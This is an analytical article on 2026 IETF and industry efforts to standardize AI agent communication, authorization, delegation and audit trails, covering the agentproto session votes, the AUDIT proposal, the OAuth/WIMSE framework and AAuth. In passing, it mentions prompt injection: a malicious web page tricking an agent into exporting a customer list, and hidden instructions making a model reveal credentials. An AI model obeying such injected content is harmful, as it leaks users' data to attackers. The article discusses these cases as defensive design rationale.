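The IETF spent much of 2026 deciding which of its groups should work on agent protocols, while payment and shopping companies shipped their own. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a session on 18 March that would survey existing efforts without forming a group. According to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*, about 40 people on site and 60 online met that week to discuss gaps in the security standards. Three proposals for new working groups followed, covering how agents find each other, how they communicate, and how others can trace what they did. None of the three groups would set authorization rules. Existing groups kept that work, and one of their drafts progressed quickly.

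### The session in Vienna

A "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, is where the IETF discusses whether to start a working group. On 23 July 2026 it held one in Vienna for a proposal called Agent Communication Protocols, or agentproto. The attendance list has 368 names. The proponents came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. They wanted a common way for agents to keep track of a task across several companies and through interruptions. In one of their examples, a user booking a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right agent several steps away.

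The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) give the results of eight shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
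| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These votes were not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm the results on the mailing list. A co-chair compiled the minutes with an AI agent and marked the speakers' names as provisional.

The votes on the charter and the scope seem to contradict each other. If the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them wanted the group but not its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "not correct" as "not complete", so some of the 124 who voted against the scope may only have wanted additions.

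The last vote is more worrying for the proposal, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to implement the result. The chairs added the question about implementation during the session, and only 110 people answered it, so it may understate the interest. But IETF standards depend on voluntary adoption, and agent makers already have alternatives. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, would rebuild on a new IETF layer when both already handle context at scale. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP was about to remove sessions, which the proponents wanted to standardize. However, somebody from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter, which one proponent took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

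### Who would handle authorization

Stephen Farrell raised the most serious security objection. He argued that the authorization information agents would pass to each other was very complicated, and that nobody had shown with a working prototype that software could handle it safely. He suggested that the IETF wait for others to build a prototype and then decide which gaps to fill.

The complexity comes from passing requests between agents. In the dinner errand, the assistant asks a booking agent for a table, and the booking agent asks the restaurant's agent. Farrell assumed that each step would add authorization information, so the restaurant would have to judge a chain of permissions from companies it may never have dealt with.

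Justin Richer complicated the rule that authority should only narrow when an agent passes it on. He said that in practice, the agent receiving it often gains rights within a limited scope. The booking agent, for example, may need to change the restaurant's table plan, which the assistant could never do. The rule still makes sense for the user's authority, but a service can't enforce it by checking that each agent has fewer permissions than the last.

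The proponents planned to leave this to other groups. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the OAuth group to decide how to express what an agent may do, and the chairs' slides listed authorization under OAuth and identity under the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group. This keeps the work with specialists and avoids a second, competing set of rules. But Kathleen Moriarty asked whether the OAuth community was represented in the discussion, and noted that people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents.

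It was also unclear who should work on revocation and auditing. Pamela Dingle said that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that credentials expire, but an audit is useful only if someone can later identify who was responsible for the agent.

The steering group has to approve a charter before a working group can form, so a show of hands isn't enough. The parallel proposal on discovery, which had its own session two days earlier, shows how approval can stall. By 31 August, its charter had enough support to pass, but one member of the steering group, Roman Danyliw, had blocked it. He asked what limits the charter's scope description set, according to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The draft charter excludes managing agents' identities and most questions of trust. At the July session,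 Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group would solve an easy problem and "have no plan to solve anything difficult", according to the IETF minutes.

For agentproto, the area director promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. It is unclear whether the steering group has since approved a charter.

### AUDIT and the record of who did what

In May, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson asked the IETF for a session on agent delegation and interaction traceability. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the public history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) gives no reason.

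Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give an example of the problem. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. It contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which agent made the mistake. Under their proposal, the evidence would come together like this:

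1. The user's software records the request and any approvals.
2. The user's agent records its decisions and what it delegated to the agency's agent.
3. The agency's agent and the airline's systems record what they did.
4. Each request carries a shared identifier and references to earlier events.
5. An auditor uses these to put the records in order and find the point where "cheap" was lost.

Keeping records separately from an agent makes it harder for one company to alter the account of what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that an agent's own log can't prove to an outsider what the agent did, so they treat the record store as separate from the agent. However, they also allow each agent to run its own store, which requires more trust in the company behind it. Signed evidence of a record's origin and a public log that makes later denial difficult are stronger safeguards, but both are optional.

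AUDIT would mainly serve the sixth property of a safe errand, a record of who acted for whom. Kühlewind and Birkholz put real-time enforcement out of scope, so AUDIT could support the refund claim but not stop the purchase. An identifier that connects a user's request to an airline's records is also a privacy risk. The risk is avoidable because, as Flanagan points out, a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

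AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, and barred presentations of specific solutions. Speakers were to present cases involving ordinary users, company cloud systems, and audio and text. Flanagan confirms that the session took place, but it is unclear whether it moved the IETF any closer to forming a working group.

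### Combining existing standards

The draft that progressed fastest doesn't define a new protocol. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to combine OAuth, WIMSE and other existing work. The six authors of the July version work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a *workload*, a running program that needs an identity of its own. Applied to the dinner errand, their design works roughly like this:

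1. The assistant receives a unique identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the identifier belongs to it.
2. The user signs in at the authorization server and approves access. The assistant then uses its own credential to collect the access token.
3. The token names the assistant as the client and the user as the person it acts for.
4. The booking service consists of several internal programs. Instead of passing the access token between them, it exchanges the token for a *transaction token*, which covers one transaction with fixed details, such as a 40-euro deposit.
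5. If the authorization server wants the user to confirm the deposit, the assistant can trigger a request on the user's phone through CIBA, the method for approval on a separate device.

The fourth step protects against a thief who finds a token in the booking service's logs. The thief might be able to use an ordinary access token for other bookings, but can't use a transaction token to start a new transaction or raise the deposit to 400 euros.

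The rule on approval is stricter than anything in MCP. An agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization", so a click in the assistant's own window isn't enough. The approval must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. But that server "MAY conclude" that a request needs the user's confirmation; it isn't required to. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when approval is needed mid-task, and that this may require new design work.

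The rules for withdrawing permission also mix requirements with options. Services notified that a user has withdrawn permission MUST enforce the withdrawal "without undue delay", which has no specified time limit, and MUST NOT keep using tokens that are no longer valid. But services only "MAY subscribe" to these notifications, so a restaurant that never subscribes may keep accepting a token until it expires.

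Delegation across companies is the weakest part. Agents SHOULD ask only for the permissions they need, and deployments SHOULD use narrower tokens when they pass authority on. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a separate draft from August, argues that existing bearer tokens give an outside service no built-in way to verify that the authority was narrowed. Any such limit often depends on the token issuer's policy. For example, if an assistant delegates a reservation to a booking agent, the restaurant has to trust that the booking agent's authority is no wider than the assistant's.

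### Changes between March and July

Kasselman and colleagues announced the first version on 2 March, with four authors. Steele of OpenAI had joined by the next version, and Parecki of Okta by the third, dated 1 June. Comparing the second version, which Kasselman and colleagues published later in March, with the fourth, of 6 July, shows how the wording developed:

| Subject | March | July |
|---|---|---|
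| Purpose | Proposes "a model" | Proposes "best practices" |
| The language model's access to credentials | No rule | It MUST NOT have any |
| Checking what an agent is and where it runs | A separate section on attestation, which determines whether an agent gets a credential | A broader "posture assessment", with no particular method required |
| The user's sign-in | No recommended method | SHOULD resist phishing, for example with a passkey |
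| The agent's task | Not defined | A "Mission", usually in ordinary language |
| Keeping full tokens out of logs | SHOULD | A description of existing OAuth advice, without its own requirement word |
| Approval in the assistant's window | MUST NOT suffice alone | Unchanged |

The most valuable addition is the ban on giving credentials to the language model. The surrounding software can attach them to requests instead, so hidden instructions in a web page can't make the model reveal them.

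The phrase "best practices" is harder to justify. Some components, such as OAuth's sign-in sequence, have been used for years. Others, including transaction tokens and the method for getting permission across companies, were still Internet-Drafts in July. The cited draft of the cross-company method had gone from version 8 to version 16 since March. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a sensible combination, but few people are likely to have run all the components together.

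According to Kasselman and colleagues, the WIMSE group had adopted the work by 9 September and replaced the original draft with its own. Adoption means the group will develop the text, not that it has approved the rules. The July version was also intended for informational status, so even its MUSTs would bind only those who choose to follow it.

Others are already building on the framework. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts it for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton works for Anthropic, which created MCP, so the same companies increasingly influence both MCP's rules and the IETF's. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they benefit from a framework in which every agent needs a managed identity. The framework also addresses a real weakness, since many agents still use static keys that aren't assigned to anyone in particular.

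### AAuth and missions

Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, is taking a different approach with a new protocol called AAuth. In AAuth, an agent signs its requests with its own key, so a stolen token is not enough to impersonate it.

In Vienna, Hardt said that the word "session" suggests a connection between two parties and may be too limiting. AAuth instead uses a *mission*, which gives a common context to the many interactions that serve one goal. For the dinner errand, the mission might be a table for four on Friday with a deposit of up to 50 euros, and the calendar, the restaurant and the wallet could each link their part of the work to it.

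Kasselman and colleagues also use the word "mission", but for something more limited. Their agent receives a mission, works out which services and permissions it needs, and makes ordinary OAuth requests. They leave the translation from mission to permissions out of scope. If a language model does this translation, it could turn "find us a free evening" into a request for full control of the calendar, and the user would have to notice this on the consent page.

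Passing the mission along with the work might make such mistakes easier to spot, but a service might then treat a request's connection to the mission as permission. Ted Hardie argued in Vienna that protocols should separate tokens that mark something as "related to mission X" from tokens that authorize an action. Otherwise, a restaurant might accept a 400-euro wine order because it plausibly belongs to a mission about dinner. Jeff Lombardo of AWS, a co-author of the combined draft, also treated the mission as a record of the original request and the work derived from it, separate from the technical connection.

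The scores below for the combined draft are based on its July wording. The AAuth scores are more tentative because they are based only on its basic design of signed requests and missions.

| Property | Combined draft | AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential is useless | Partly met: the agent's main credential "MUST" be tied to its identity, but access tokens may still be bearer tokens | Likely met, unless the thief also gets the key |
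| A credential works at one service only | Partly met: deployments SHOULD "prefer audience-restricted" tokens | Likely met if the signature covers the service's address |
| Authority is minimal and only narrows | Partly met: SHOULD, with little that an outside service can verify | Uncertain; a shared goal doesn't limit each agent's permissions |
| A person approves the actual action | Partly met: strong rules once the server decides to ask | Not met by a mission alone, which covers a class of actions |
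| The user can withdraw permission with effect | Partly met: prompt enforcement, but only by services that receive the warning | Possible if every service checks that the mission is still open |
| A record shows who acted for whom | Mostly met: deployments "MUST produce durable audit logs" | Helped by a common mission, if services record it |

The combined draft is clearly easier to adopt, because companies already run OAuth servers and can add its protections one at a time. This is also its main weakness, because companies can stop after adding the easy ones. AAuth could avoid this by having no bearer mode to fall back to, just as QUIC has no unencrypted mode. But Google backed QUIC, and AAuth would need a similarly powerful backer, or many agent makers and services that agreed to change together.

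### The OpenID Foundation and NIST

Two bodies outside the IETF could help turn such designs into requirements. One is the OpenID Foundation, which published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. The white paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegated authority, according to Darinor's security blog post *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026).

Impersonation here means that an agent uses an employee's token and appears in every log as the employee. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list, the logs show the employee exporting it. As Darinor explains, the remedy has existed since January 2020, when the IETF published a method for exchanging tokens. The new token has one field for the user and another for the agent acting on the user's behalf. It can also list earlier agents in the chain. This improves the record but doesn't limit what the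 last agent may do, because the standard requires services to ignore the earlier agents when deciding on access.

A white paper can't require anything, but the Foundation's specifications and tests can have real force. Its specifications include CIBA and the warning system that Kasselman and colleagues rely on to withdraw permission. The Foundation could write a strict profile for agents and certify products against it, as it did with FAPI for banks. Certification would still be voluntary until a regulator, a large buyer or an industry scheme required it.

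NIST has similar limits. In February 2026 it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, with comments open until April. Such papers are an early step toward a practical guide, which typically shows companies how to build a secure system from available products, but private companies don't have to follow these guides. NIST has more influence when federal agencies require the products they buy to follow its recommendations, so its work would affect agents sold to the government sooner than a free consumer assistant that makes restaurant reservations.

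### Waiting for evidence

The history of TLS 1.3 and IPsec supports Farrell's advice to wait for a working prototype. Early analysis caught a serious flaw in TLS 1.3, and a weak mode in IPsec lasted two decades. A complicated system for passing authority between companies could contain mistakes that last just as long, and nobody has yet shown one working safely at scale. Grace Rachmany suggested in Vienna that what the proponents called fragmentation might only be early experimentation.

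But companies release agent products without waiting for the IETF. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of communicating, and security gaps caused by keys left available to any program. When one of these frameworks becomes popular, its defaults spread before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. The prototype that settles Farrell's doubts might also be a product with millions of users, which would give its maker little reason to change it.

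The IETF should probably treat the simple and difficult parts separately. Audience restriction, separate fields for user and agent, and approval of an exact payment use published methods, so waiting would teach the IETF relatively little about them. Chains of agents across several companies need prototypes and hostile testing before they are standardized. In Vienna, Brian Trammell made the related suggestion of finding the smallest set of new building blocks that agents need. Eliot Lear warned that overall frameworks can go unused, but thought the work would be worthwhile if it produced even one or two building blocks.

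Much of this work belongs naturally in the OAuth group. Flanagan reports that the group spent its autumn meetings asking whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. It also still has to finish OAuth 2.1 and the repair of bearer tokens. None of the three proposed groups would decide when an agent has to ask a person, and Kasselman and colleagues leave that decision to each authorization server.
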